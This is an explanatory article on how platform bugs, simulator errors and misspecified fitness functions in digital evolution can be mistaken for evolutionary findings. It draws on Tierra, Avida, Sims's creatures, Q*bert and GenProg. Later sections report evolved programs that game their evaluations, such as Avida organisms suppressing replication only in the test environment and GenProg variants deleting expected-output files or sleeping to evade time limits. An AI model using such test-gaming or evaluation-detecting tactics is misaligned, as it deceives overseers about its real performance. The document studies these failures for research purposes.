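# Platform Bugs and Implementation Artifacts Mistaken for Evolutionary Findings

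## How a program fault can look like an evolutionary finding

Digital evolution is the study of evolution in programs or data structures that reproduce, mutate and compete inside a computer. Biologists use it for experiments that would take too long in living organisms, and engineers use it to breed designs, such as a gait for a legged robot. In both uses, the population adapts to its platform, the software and any hardware in which it evolves. If a fault in the platform helps some individuals reproduce, selection spreads the traits that exploit it, as it would any other useful trait. The experimenter sees a new, successful behaviour and may report it as a discovery about evolution.

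An experiment of this sort needs a population, a way of copying its members, occasional copying errors, and some reason why certain members leave more copies than others. Copying and error are easy to program, since the computer only has to duplicate a data structure in memory, the genome, and occasionally change an element of the duplicate at random. Selection usually takes one of two forms, which *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares to horse breeding and natural selection. In the breeding form, the experimenter writes a fitness function, an automatic score that decides which individuals reproduce. For the legged robot, the score might be the distance it walks before it falls. In the natural form, self-copying programs share a limited supply of processor time and memory without any fitness function, and those that copy themselves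 faster or survive longer leave more descendants.

### Tierra, Avida, simulated creatures and games

Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, has no fitness function. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* treats processor time as the counterpart of energy and memory as the counterpart of space. The programs live in the "soup", a block of memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. They all descend from one hand-written program of 80 instructions that only copies itself. Each program gets a short turn on the processor. When the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the "reaper" starts removing programs, mostly those that are old or have made many execution errors. Mutations are random bit flips, which occur about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied and at a slower background rate across the whole soup. Within the first few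 million executed instructions, Ray typically saw what he called parasites, programs of 45 instructions that had lost the copying routine and ran a neighbour's instead. Resistant hosts followed, and then hyper-parasites, which took over the parasites' processor time.

Avida, which Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown began in 1993, also runs self-copying programs. Each program has its own protected memory, usually on a grid, and the experimenter can give extra processor time to programs that carry out chosen calculations, such as logical operations on input numbers. Selection in Avida often mixes the two forms, because a program must copy itself and does so sooner if it gets the extra time. The self-copying programs in Tierra and Avida are called digital organisms.

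Simulated creatures are bodies of jointed blocks controlled by small networks. They move in a program that computes gravity, friction and collisions. A fitness function scores each creature, for example by how far it swam in ten seconds of simulated time. The body and controller evolve together.

In evolutionary games the individuals are simpler still. Each agent carries genes that determine its decisions in an encounter, such as whether to cooperate or cheat, and its payoff affects how many offspring it leaves. The mathematics of evolutionary game theory can predict the best strategy in simple settings. *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods* (2014) argues that finite populations, frequent mutation and spatial interaction require simulation, and that mathematics remains crucial for validating the simulations. Experimenters with games can thus compare a simplified run with a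 known answer, whereas Ray had no equation that predicted parasites.

### Bugs and artifacts

The clearest definitions come from work on simulated societies. *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) defines an error, which programmers call a bug, as a mismatch between a model and what its developer believes it to be. One example is a loop that should run through every agent but runs through only some of them. Under this definition, nobody can identify a bug from the code alone, because they also need to know what the developer intended. A program that replaces 2 + 2 with 5 has no bug if its developer wanted it to do that.

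An artifact is a different sort of mistake, in which the program works as its developer believes but the developer is wrong about which part of it causes the result. Galán and colleagues distinguish core assumptions, which the developer considers important to the model's purpose, from accessory assumptions, which are there only because the program will not run without them. For example, a modeller studying how neighbours influence each other has to lay the agents out somehow, and might pick a grid of square cells. If the main result vanishes on a grid of hexagonal cells, it was an artifact. Once somebody discovers that the grid matters, Galán and colleagues no longer count the result as an artifact, because the label depends on what the developer knows.

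In Tierra, Ray could make the length of a program's turn on the processor depend on the size of its genome. A constant turn favours small programs, a turn that grows faster than genome size favours large ones, and a proportional turn is neutral. Ray knew this and used the neutral setting for his longest runs. If someone kept the turn constant, saw the genomes shrink and concluded that evolution tends towards simplicity, they would be reporting an artifact of the setting, even if the code had no bugs.

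Galán and colleagues also trace where each kind of mistake enters the process of turning an informal idea into running code. They divide this process among four roles, though one person often fills several or all.

| Role | Product | How a bug can enter | How an artifact can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thematician | A description in ordinary language | The modeller misunderstands the description | It cannot: the description contains only core assumptions |
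| Modeller | A formal specification | Rarely, since formal language leaves little to misunderstand | The description left a choice open, such as who counts as a neighbour, and the choice matters |
| Computer scientist | A version that a computer can execute | The specification omits a detail or asks for something computers do not do, such as exact real-number arithmetic | The choice of random number generator or operating system affects the result |
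| Programmer | The code | A coding mistake, such as the loop that skips agents | It cannot: no free choices remain |

The two cells that rule artifacts out do so only by definition. In practice, programmers constantly make choices that the specification leaves open. To implement the informal idea "organisms compete for space", somebody has to decide whether a newborn replaces the oldest neighbour, a random neighbour or a random member of the whole population, and often does so while writing the loop. Galán and colleagues concede that many specifications exist only in the developer's mind. They add that a published paper usually describes the modeller's version, while the results come from the code. Even a referee who reads the paper closely is therefore reviewing a different model from the one that produced the data.

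### Four ways to be misled

Evolutionary experiments can go wrong in ways other than bugs and artifacts. Four cases need separate names, and an invented example of each shows how they differ.

- A bug: every organism should pay for copying with processor time, but a mistyped comparison exempts genomes longer than 255 instructions, and long genomes take over.
- An artifact: newborns always replace the neighbour to the north, because that was quick to code. Cooperation spreads, and it disappears when newborns replace a random neighbour.
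- An unintended platform feature: the instruction set includes a command that reads the computer's clock, which the designer added for record-keeping, and organisms evolve that use the clock to coordinate their copying.
- A fitness function that asks for the wrong thing: the experimenter wants an economical walk and scores energy used per minute, and the creatures lie down.

An exploit is an evolved behaviour that scores well because of a bug, a numerical error or an unintended feature. The long genomes and the clock-reading organisms are exploits, but the creatures that lie down are not, because the platform worked as intended and they score well only because the fitness function was badly specified. Lehman and colleagues, who collected practitioners' anecdotes of evolutionary surprises, also list misspecified fitness functions separately from the discovery of hidden bugs.

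Tierra's parasites are harder to classify. Ray designed the memory protection to stop programs from overwriting each other but let them read and run each other's code. The parasites involve no bug, and Ray described this rule openly, but a platform without it could not produce this kind of parasite. Parasites did evolve in Tierra, but the claim that they evolve wherever programs compete for memory would need evidence from platforms with other rules.

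Claims about the program and claims about evolution are checked in different ways. Verification means checking whether the program does what its specification says. Validation means checking whether the model supports the claim the researcher wants to make about the world, or about evolution in general. Galán and colleagues describe this as how useful the model is for a certain purpose. A correct program may be useless for that purpose, and one with a bug may still be useful if the bug does not affect the result in question.

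Of the four invented cases, verification reliably catches only the mistyped comparison. The rule about the northern neighbour passes because the code follows it. The clock command also works as documented, and the specification contains no rule against organisms having it. The fitness function accurately returns the energy used per minute by a creature lying on its side. In the scheme of Galán and colleagues, this last case could count as an error in translating an informal wish into a formal specification, but a programmer who compares the code with the written specification would find nothing wrong.

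### Why selection turns up faults that testing misses

Programmers test software on inputs they have thought of and sometimes on random ones. An evolving population tries a very large number of variants, and selection multiplies any that increase fitness.

Suppose one birth in 100,000 produces a genome that exploits a fault in the platform, and the exploit gives its carrier 10% more offspring than the other organisms have. The population holds 3,600 organisms on a 60-by-60 grid, a common size in Avida work. With 3,600 births per generation, a new carrier appears about once every 28 generations.

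Most of these carriers leave no lasting line. A single organism that can expect 1.1 offspring will often have none, by bad luck. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out the odds early in the history of population genetics: if offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution (the pattern of independent random events) with mean 1 + s, and s is small, then a new mutant's chance of spreading is about 2s. Bürger (2026), in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes*, reviews this result and its refinements. With s = 0.1 the chance is about 0.2, so one exploit in five succeeds. The expected wait for a successful one is

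1 / (3,600 × 0.00001 × 0.2) ≈ 139 generations.

According to *Sweeps in time*, the exploit then takes roughly 2 ln(2Nₑs)/s generations to spread. Here 2Nₑ is the number of gene copies in a population whose members carry two each. For 3,600 single-copy genomes, the formula gives 2 ln(360)/0.1, or about 118 generations. On average, half the population carries the exploit by about generation 200, and all of it does by about generation 260.

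If the programmer tests 1,000 random genomes before the experiment starts, and each has the same 1-in-100,000 chance of triggering the fault, the probability that at least one triggers it is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%.

The comparison is a little unfair to the programmer, because 139 generations contain 500,000 births. Someone who tested 500,000 random genomes could expect to hit the fault five times, and would almost certainly hit it at least once. But he would then have to notice five scores slightly above the rest among half a million, whereas selection leaves him with 3,600 copies of the exploit.

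Selection improves the odds of reaching a fault far more when the fault requires two changes. If each change has a 1 in 100,000 chance, a random genome has both about once in ten billion. But if each change alone brings a 10% advantage, the population can acquire one and then the other in something like 500 generations. If the first change brings no benefit by itself, most of this improvement disappears.

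The figures rest on several assumptions, some of which matter a good deal:

- An advantage of 10% is not very small. The exact chance for Poisson offspring is the positive solution S of 1 − S = e^(−1.1S), about 0.176, which lengthens the wait to 158 generations.
- Offspring numbers may vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* gives the general rule as 2s divided by the variance in offspring number. A variance of 2 halves the chance and doubles the wait. On the other hand, some evolutionary algorithms always carry the best scorer into the next generation unchanged. If the exploit yields the best score, bad luck cannot remove it, and the wait falls to 28 generations.
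- The population has a constant size and mixes freely. If newborns stay next to their parents on a grid, the exploit spreads more slowly.
- No rival improvement overtakes the exploit while it is still rare.
- Random genomes trigger the fault as often as births do. This probably flatters the programmer, since in ordinary machine languages, as Ray points out, almost no possible program works at all, and many faults will show only in a program that does.

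The wait is also an average. About 63% of runs have produced a successful exploit by generation 139, and about 95% have by generation 417.

Real runs are long enough for a rare fault to matter. The contest between hosts and parasites that Ray described lasted a billion instructions. His ancestral program needed 813 instructions for each copy after its first, so a billion instructions allow about 1.2 million births, and a 1-in-100,000 fault would occur about a dozen times. Another of Ray's runs lasted fifteen billion instructions, and he did not examine it in detail. He looked at one program from the end and found that it had evolved a known programming trick for faster copying, in which each pass through the copying loop does the work of three. Anything else that evolved in that run could easily have escaped notice.

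### Why surprise cannot mark an error

An unexpected output is good evidence of a bug in an accounting program, but in digital evolution many experimenters hope for unexpected results. Ray wanted the organisms in Tierra to evolve structures that their creator had neither designed nor foreseen, and he left out a fitness function because freely evolving creatures would find ways of exploiting each other "that we would never think of".

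Surprise also depends on the experimenter. Lehman and colleagues define it as an outcome that differs significantly from expectation, and they point out that the only way to learn the outcome of many programs is to run them. Correct code can therefore produce surprising results. A bug may also produce the result the experimenter expected, which is more worrying because nobody then has a reason to look for it.

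Galán and colleagues quote the political scientist Robert Axelrod on the difficulty of knowing whether an unexpected result reflects a programming mistake or a surprising consequence of the model. He reports that confirming that a model was correctly programmed took substantially more work than programming it. They also cite Robert Axtell and Joshua Epstein, who observed that the large-scale patterns in agent-based models often persist despite changes in how individual agents perform. A bug in the agents can therefore leave the overall results looking reasonable.

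Tierra provides an example of each situation, one in which the mechanism was worked out and one in which it was not. Ray could explain his original parasite instruction by instruction, and every step followed from a rule he had written down. Flipping one bit in instruction 42 of the ancestor turns the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the genome. The mutant therefore measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those 45, so its offspring lack the copying routine. Ray found that these offspring cannot reproduce alone but do reproduce beside an intact ancestor.

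A later parasite, which could overcome the resistant hosts, had seven additional instructions "of unknown origin". Ray suspected that sloppy copying by parasites was moving pieces of code between programs, a process he compared to sex, though he had not worked out the mechanism. He may well have been right, but a reader cannot tell from the description alone whether this was a crude form of genetic exchange or a flaw in how the simulator handles memory. Settling the question would require tracing the seven instructions to their source.

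## First-hand reports of evolved creatures and organisms exploiting faults

In several other experiments, researchers did trace a strange result to its source. For years most of these accounts circulated only by word of mouth, because the researchers fixed the fault, reran the experiment and published the second version. Lehman and colleagues asked the people involved to write their accounts down, and knew of no earlier collection like it.

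### How Lehman and colleagues gathered their cases

The three organisers, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic, sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution. They chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, covering the work of more than 50 researchers, and describe the result as a "greatest hits" collection. All co-authors of a chosen submission became co-authors of the article, so the stories mostly come from people who ran the experiments. *Artificial Life* published the final version in spring 2020. Lehman and colleagues call it fact-checked but do not explain how they checked it.

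The organisers sorted the anecdotes into four groups: misspecified fitness functions, "unintended debugging", valid solutions beyond what the experimenter expected, and convergence with biology. These groups mostly reflect how the result struck the experimenter, so all four include cases that used an unintended property of the platform. The first group includes GenProg, a program-repair system whose candidates passed tests without repairing anything. The second includes Sims's swimmers, and the third includes Adrian Thompson's circuit, which relied on quirks of a single chip. The fourth includes an accidental genome-doubling mechanism in Avida.

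### Free energy in physics simulators

At each time step, a physics simulator calculates the forces, updates every velocity and position, and checks for collisions. It checks nothing between steps, so the programmer has to choose a method and a step length that look right for ordinary movements. But a population under selection for speed will also produce unusual movements.

Karl Sims, well known for the block creatures he evolved in simulation in 1994, ran into this problem when he selected for swimming. His simulator first used the explicit Euler method, the simplest way to advance a simulation by one time step. It assumes that velocity and force keep their starting values throughout the step. According to Lehman and colleagues, this worked well for typical motion, but errors accumulated when the motion was faster. Creatures evolved that twitched small body parts very quickly and moved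 through the water at unrealistic speeds.

A weight on a frictionless spring shows how such a method can create energy. Let x be the displacement of the weight, v its velocity, ω its frequency in radians per second and h the time step. One Euler step gives

x_new = x + hv

v_new = v − hω²x

The energy per unit of mass is E = ½(v² + ω²x²), and on a real frictionless spring it never changes. When the new values go into this formula, the terms containing xv cancel and leave

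E_new = (1 + ω²h²)E

Every step therefore adds energy, wherever the weight happens to be. The gain depends on the square of the frequency, which makes it easy to overlook. With a step of 0.01 seconds the energy grows as follows:

| Frequency | Factor per step | Factor after 1 second | Factor after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rad/s | 1.0001 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 3 rad/s | 1.0009 | 1.09 | 2.5 |
| 10 rad/s | 1.01 | 2.7 | 21,000 |

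Water hides the error further because it takes energy out of a moving body. If a simple drag slows the weight at a rate γ, the square of the size of its swing changes by a factor of 1 − γh + ω²h² at each step. The swing dies away if ω²h is smaller than γ and grows without limit if it is larger. With γ = 0.5 per second and the same time step, growth begins at about 7 rad/s. At 1 rad/s, the squared swing falls to 61.2% of its starting value after one second, close to the correct 60.7%, so a programmer who tested only that movement would miss the error. At 10 rad/s, it should also fall to about 61%, but it rises to 165%.

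Small parts can make this worse, because a lighter weight on the same spring oscillates faster. Cutting the mass to a quarter doubles the frequency and quadruples ω²h. The spring example illustrates the mechanism but does not reconstruct Sims's code, since his creatures were jointed bodies with muscles and had to push against the water to get anywhere.

The system Sims published in 1994 used a Runge–Kutta method instead. Such methods sample the forces several times within a step, and his version also estimated the error and adjusted the step length. For the frictionless spring at 10 rad/s, the standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta method loses about one part in 700,000 of the energy in a second, while Euler's method nearly triples the energy.

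Sims found a second fault when he selected for jumping. Some creatures evolved to strike the corners of two of their body parts together in a way that triggered an error in the code for detecting and resolving collisions, which threw them into the air. Lehman and colleagues say that Sims patched both faults and that other, physically possible ways of moving then evolved. They do not say how he noticed the faults or what he changed in the collision code. But Sims warned in print in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit energy leaks and even round-off errors, so the account does not rest entirely on a memory more than twenty years old.

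Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, made of small cells of muscle-like and supporting material, for locomotion. To save computing time, the simulator used long time steps for bodies with few cells and short ones for bodies with many, which it treated as unstable. Robots evolved with only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact and pushed them out with an upward force. These pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

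The step length strongly affects how much energy the corrective force can return. In an invented example, a cell falling at 1 metre per second can sink 1 millimetre into the ground in a 0.001-second step and 10 millimetres in a 0.01-second step. If the force acts like a compressed spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step can return 100 times as much.

Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and adjusted the calculation of the time step. The rule about cell numbers may have been coded exactly as they intended, but it let a robot's genome influence how accurately the simulator modelled that robot. Selection then favoured the genomes whose robots were modelled least accurately.

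Evolved creatures can also exceed the limits of commercial physics engines. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey describe how they rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and 2000 on ordinary PCs with a commercial engine. They rewarded creatures for moving through water or over land in trials of 10 to 50 simulated seconds, generally with a time step of 0.05 seconds. They tried to limit the forces on the joints, but some creatures still evolved movements too violent for the engine to resolve at that time step. Numerical errors built up until the engine failed to find a solution, and the body parts flew off in random directions.

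Taylor and Massey added two checks. The engine issued warnings when a failure of this sort was close, so they counted the warnings for each creature and abandoned the trial when the count passed a threshold. They also looked for impossibly high velocities and stopped any trial in which a creature had already "exploded". Other engines they tried had weaknesses too, and they thought evolution would almost inevitably run into them. The two checks suit violent failures, but a creature that gained 10% more energy than it should, like the slowest spring in the table, would probably pass both.

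*EC surprising us again* (March 2026), a post from a laboratory at the University of Tsukuba, describes a student who was evolving soft robots with a standard genetic algorithm. The student sent the supervisor a graph of the best fitness in each generation, which rose and then levelled off, as the supervisor would expect from a run that was working well. Knowing that the problem was tricky, the supervisor asked for a video, which showed the best robot using a bug in the physics simulation to fly away. The post does not identify the bug, so it is weaker evidence about mechanism than Cheney's account, but it is good evidence that a fitness curve alone cannot reveal an exploit.

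A video does not show whether strange behavior comes from faulty physics or a badly chosen score. Peter Krcah, who also built on Sims's work, selected creatures for jumping and scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures scored nearly ten times higher than before. When Krcah watched them, he saw tall, top-heavy poles that kicked off and somersaulted, swinging their feet high into the air. The physics was correct, but the score was badly chosen. On screen, a somersaulting pole looks as absurd as a flying robot, and only examining the forces can show which one results from a physics fault.

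Some researchers now test the simulator before they start. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), on the evolution of signalling in small wheeled robots called e-pucks, identifies the exploitation of simulator flaws as a risk. The researchers rebuilt the robot from an existing model in the simulator PyBullet and verified each component before using it. These checks should catch a wheel with the wrong radius or a sensor pointing the wrong way. They are less certain to catch a fault like Cheney's, where the time-step rule and the ground contact might each have passed a separate test.

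### An aircraft brake and a disabled motor

In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software engineer, tried to evolve a program to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the program controls their braking pressure. A good program stops the aircraft quickly without too much strain on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot. Feldt expected the task to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

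Feldt was suspicious and looked for bugs in the evolutionary algorithm. He found none, so he turned to the simulator. The evolved programs produced a braking force so large that the computer could not store its value correctly. In some cases the stored value was zero. The simulator then computed that there was no strain on the aircraft, and the program received a perfect score for a landing that would have torn the aircraft apart.

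Whole numbers in a computer can wrap around to zero when they exceed their range. A 16-bit counter, for example, can hold values up to 65,535, and adding one more returns it to 0. But Lehman and colleagues call Feldt's case a floating-point overflow, and in standard floating-point arithmetic a number that grows too large becomes infinity, not zero. Perhaps Feldt's simulator converted a large floating-point value into a whole number, or used a non-standard format. Lehman and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy or how he repaired the calculation, but they report that the experience led him to propose evolution as a way of testing software.

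Feldt became suspicious because good solutions came too soon. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen had the opposite experience in 1996, when they evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot arm towards a target in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. They watched the arm and found that the change had disabled its main motor, so it could no longer turn directly towards distant targets. The evolved networks instead turned the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round, and repeated this until the arm reached the target.

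This case is a useful warning because the population solved the task even though the bug made it harder. Moriarty and Miikkulainen knew how long the task had taken before the change. A researcher without that comparison would have seen networks completing the task with an odd but effective technique, and could have written a paper about it.

### Q*bert and other games

In NERO, a game released in 2005, players train robots that evolve during play, and put up walls so that the robots learn to steer round them. During development, robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the commercial game engine and carried them straight up the walls. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots walked round the walls.

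The best-documented case involves Q*bert, an old arcade game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) compared two evolutionary algorithms on eight Atari games, including Q*bert. The one that found the bug is a simple algorithm from the 1970s. It starts with a neural network of about 1.7 million parameters that reads the screen and picks a joystick movement. In each round it creates 798 variants by adding random noise to the parameters, plays the game once with each, and moves the network towards a weighted average of the 50 best, using the game score as the fitness.

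In one of the resulting behaviours, the player completes the first level and then hops about seemingly at random. The game does not move on to the next level, and the platforms blink and the score climbs until the episode ends. According to Lehman and colleagues, this raised the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million, far beyond the 99,999 at which the game's counter resets to zero. Even the original developers, who had worked on a different version of the game, did not know about the bug.

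The results in the original paper are more modest. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks on Q*bert for the full time, then tested each one 30 times with small differences in how the game started. The best network reached the huge scores in only eight tests and scored low in the other 22. Its mean was 263,242, with a standard deviation of 433,050. The other two networks averaged 16,673 and 5,137. "Nearly a million" is therefore the score when the exploit works. The single best episode and the three means give four very different estimates of how well the algorithm plays Q*bert.

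The two articles also disagree about a second behaviour, in which the player repeatedly lures an enemy into following it off the edge of the pyramid, so that both die, and continues indefinitely. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player loses a life each time but earns enough points from the enemy to gain a new one. If so, the game is working as designed and the network has found a dull but legitimate way to score. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, call it a known bug in which the game fails to count the death. Since people so close to the experiment published two incompatible explanations, the mechanisms given in less thoroughly documented anecdotes deserve some caution.

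Chrabaszcz and colleagues found both behaviours by watching the networks play. They could not explain why the level failed to advance, and they did not try to fix the game. They kept the scores in their results and described the bug. It had little effect on their comparison of the two algorithms because their statistical test used only the rank of each score, so a score of a million counted no more than any other score that ranked first.

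### Avida organisms that stopped copying during a test

In Charles Ofria's Avida experiment, unlike in the cases above, the fault was in a measurement he had added to control the experiment. He was studying populations with high mutation rates, where organisms can succeed by copying themselves faster or by having genomes that mutations rarely damage. They copy themselves faster by performing calculations that earn them extra processor time. Ofria wanted to study only the effect of resistance to mutations, so he tried to prevent any improvement in copying speed.

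He set up the system to pause at every mutation and measure how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise, the mutant returned to the population. Copying speeds should therefore never have increased. They stayed constant for a while, but then started to rise.

Ofria eventually discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same input numbers, while the numbers in the main population varied. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test inputs. The test recorded them as slow or sterile, so they passed, and back in the population they performed the calculations and copied quickly.

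His first repair was to draw the test inputs from the same random distribution that the organisms met in the population. This helped, but copying speeds continued to rise. Organisms had evolved that performed the rewarded calculations only some of the time. Suppose an organism performs one with probability p. It survives a single test with probability 1 − p, then performs the calculation back in the population with probability p. The probability of both is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½, when the organism survives half its tests and still collects the reward half the time.

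Ofria's second repair worked. He stopped relying on the separate environment and instead tracked the copying speed of organisms along each line of descent in the population itself, deleting in real time any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

The code did what Ofria had written at every stage, so checking it against its specification would not have revealed the problem. He noticed it because he specifically expected copying speeds not to rise, and he measured them in the population as well as in the test. If he had trusted the test and looked only at which genomes took over, he might well have attributed their success to resistance to mutations.

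Two sources more than a decade older than the collection support parts of the story. O'Neill (2003), in *Digital Evolution*, quotes the microbiologist Richard Lenski, who worked with Ofria, on a method of testing every new mutation in Avida and allowing or disallowing it according to its effect on fitness. Discover (2005) reported that Ofria had tried to stop organisms from adapting by killing every mutant that passed a test for improvement, and presented this as an example of digital organisms outwitting him. Both accounts come from the same laboratory, so they confirm that the experiment happened but do not independently confirm the explanation.

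### Other faults in Avida and Tierra

Chris Adami, who led the early work on Avida, has said that bugs affected its evolution more directly. He told O'Neill that his team would leave the system running overnight and find "weird things" in the morning. Evolution had taken a strange path, "not because the world dictated it, but because some bug dictated it". He said it took about five years to know the system well enough. Adami describes no individual bug, so it is unclear from the interview what the organisms exploited or whether any affected results were published.

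After Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida in 2003 to show how complex functions can evolve, many creationists downloaded the software repeatedly, hoping to find a fatal flaw. Ofria told Discover that they had found a few minor glitches but nothing serious. This is more reassuring than a lack of complaints from friendly users would be, but Ofria himself judged which glitches were minor.

One unintended mechanism in Avida is known in detail. Referees of a paper on sexual reproduction pointed out that the data fell into two clusters. The researchers found that one group of populations had genomes of about 50 instructions, like the ancestor's, and the other had genomes about twice as long.

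A mutation in the copying loop can cause an Avida organism to produce offspring with exactly twice its genome. In the ancestor, each pass through the loop copies one instruction and then checks whether it was the last in the genome. If a mutation inserts a second copy instruction into the loop, the check runs only after every two copies. In a genome of 51 instructions, the last instruction is copy 51, but the checks run after copies 50 and 52, so copying doesn't stop. Avida genomes are circular, so copying continues from the beginning and reaches the last instruction again at copy 102. Because 102 is even, a check runs at that point and copying stops, with the genome copied twice. If the genome had an even number of instructions, copying would stop after the first full copy.

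Lehman and colleagues present this as convergence with biology, because genome duplication also occurs in nature. The comparison is fair for the outcome, because whole genomes did double and some of the doubled lines prospered. But how often doubling happens depends on how one loop in a hand-written ancestor is arranged. A researcher who used these populations to estimate how readily genomes double in evolution would mostly be measuring the effect of that loop.

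Some of Krcah's swimming creatures carried a tiny fin with no apparent function, rather like a vestigial organ. The fin had started as a large block early in the creature's ancestry. Krcah's mutation routine could shrink or move a body part but never remove it, so selection reduced the block to the minimum size and moved it to where it did least harm. Any part that becomes a hindrance in his system is therefore almost guaranteed to become vestigial.

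The collection describes Tierra's parasites and their successors, which relied on pattern matching between pieces of code. Ray had built in that feature on purpose, and the collection contains no comparable story of a bug in Tierra.

### Networks that ignored the food

A fault can also lie in the sequence of events that the experimenter presents. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune studied catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old knowledge when it learns something new, by evolving networks that had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Each network encountered every object several times and was rewarded or punished for eating it. Which objects were edible changed at random in every generation, so networks could not inherit the answers.

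Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of the information about the objects. They apparently learned which foods were safe without being able to see them. The researchers found that the program always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by reversing its last response. They solved the problem by randomising the order. If each object is equally likely to be food or poison, regardless of the one before, the alternating rule is right only half the time.

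The researchers could not have detected the fault from the scores alone, because a network that had really learned would also have scored well. They noticed it when they examined the winning networks and saw that their structure was too simple for the task. The same trick would have been much harder to recognise in a larger network with a hundred idle connections.

### How much weight the accounts can bear

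The best of these reports are convincing about what happened. They name the people involved, describe the fault step by step, and often include a repair that tests the explanation. If alternating presentation caused the sparse networks' high scores, random presentation should remove the advantage, and it did. Ofria's first repair was just as informative because copying speeds kept rising, which showed him that his explanation was incomplete. The accounts of Feldt's brake and the Tsukuba robot don't include a repair that tests the explanation, so they support their explanations less firmly.

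The collection cannot show how common such faults are, because the organisers asked for stories of surprise and kept roughly a third of the submissions. Nobody counted the experiments that ran without incident, so the 32 printed cases cannot be converted into a rate. Lehman and colleagues propose surveying practitioners to measure how often surprises occur, but note that the survey would also rely on self-reports.

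The collection includes only faults that somebody caught. The clues were mostly conspicuous, such as robots that walked up walls, a brake that was perfect within a few generations, or a network too small for its task. A fault that made cooperation evolve 5% more often would leave no such clue, particularly if the experimenter expected cooperation to evolve. None of the accounts describes a published finding about evolution that its authors later withdrew because of the fault. The accounts show that selection readily exploits faults, but not that such exploits have been published as discoveries.

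Publishing habits make first-hand reports of exploited faults hard to find in papers. Lehman and colleagues note that authors usually report their final, successful experiments as if they had run no others, and that reviewers often penalize those who do otherwise. Some projects end before they have a successful experiment to report. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring the candidates with the physicists' model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, but the next results violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

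Researchers have also suspected faults where there were none. Babak Hodjat's team evolved a set of rules for a standard switching problem and got a solution that seemed to have too few rules to be correct. They assumed that the fitness calculation had a bug, but the solution passed when they tested it on every possible input. It needed fewer rules because it made use of the order in which the system evaluated them. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, nearly dismissed a more important result. In his simulations, some populations kept cooperative genes that should have disappeared because they put their carriers at a disadvantage. These genes overlapped with genes essential for survival, which he took for an uninteresting artifact of the software until colleagues at a laboratory meeting told him that overlapping genes exist in nature.

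## Evolved programs that exploited their scoring code

Babak Hodjat's team could test its suspiciously short set of rules on every possible input. Researchers who evolve ordinary computer programs can rarely do this. Nobody can run a sorting program on every possible list, for example. Instead, researchers run each candidate program on a selection of inputs and score the results. The scoring code consists of the tests and measuring routines they use to do this.

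Programs are selected by score to be parents of the next batch. A program can score well without doing its task by passing the tests on a technicality. It can also interfere with the tests, because it usually runs on the same computer as the scoring code and may have access to the same files and memory. A simulated swimmer cannot open its simulator's files, though it can exploit faulty physics.

### GenProg and the tic-tac-toe player

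GenProg, a program-repair system, takes a faulty program and a set of tests that a correct version should pass. Variants that pass more tests are likely to have more offspring. Lehman and colleagues describe three cases where variants scored well without repairing anything.

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly. Their tests checked whether the output was in order, but not whether it contained the same numbers as the input. GenProg evolved a variant that always returned an empty list. Tests of this kind typically look for adjacent numbers in the wrong order, and an empty list has none, so it always passes. The scoring code ran as written, so this was a badly specified fitness function and not a bug.

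In other experiments, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, but when the researchers read the programs, they were still clearly broken. One variant had deleted the text files, and the scoring code gave full marks when the files were missing. The other programs then scored perfectly too, which made the fault easy to notice. If the variant had overwritten the files with its own output, it alone would have scored perfectly and would have looked like a success.

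Another project limited the processor time a program could use, to stop runaway computations. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or banning certain behaviours eventually led to real repairs in all of these cases. They do not say how many runs went wrong first.

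The evolved tic-tac-toe player scored well by crashing its opponents' programs. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament in which players needed five in a row on an unlimited board. Most students entered conventional search programs, but one entered an evolved neural network whose output units used an exponential function, which let it choose extremely distant squares. Evolution favoured networks that did so on their first move, because the opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match.

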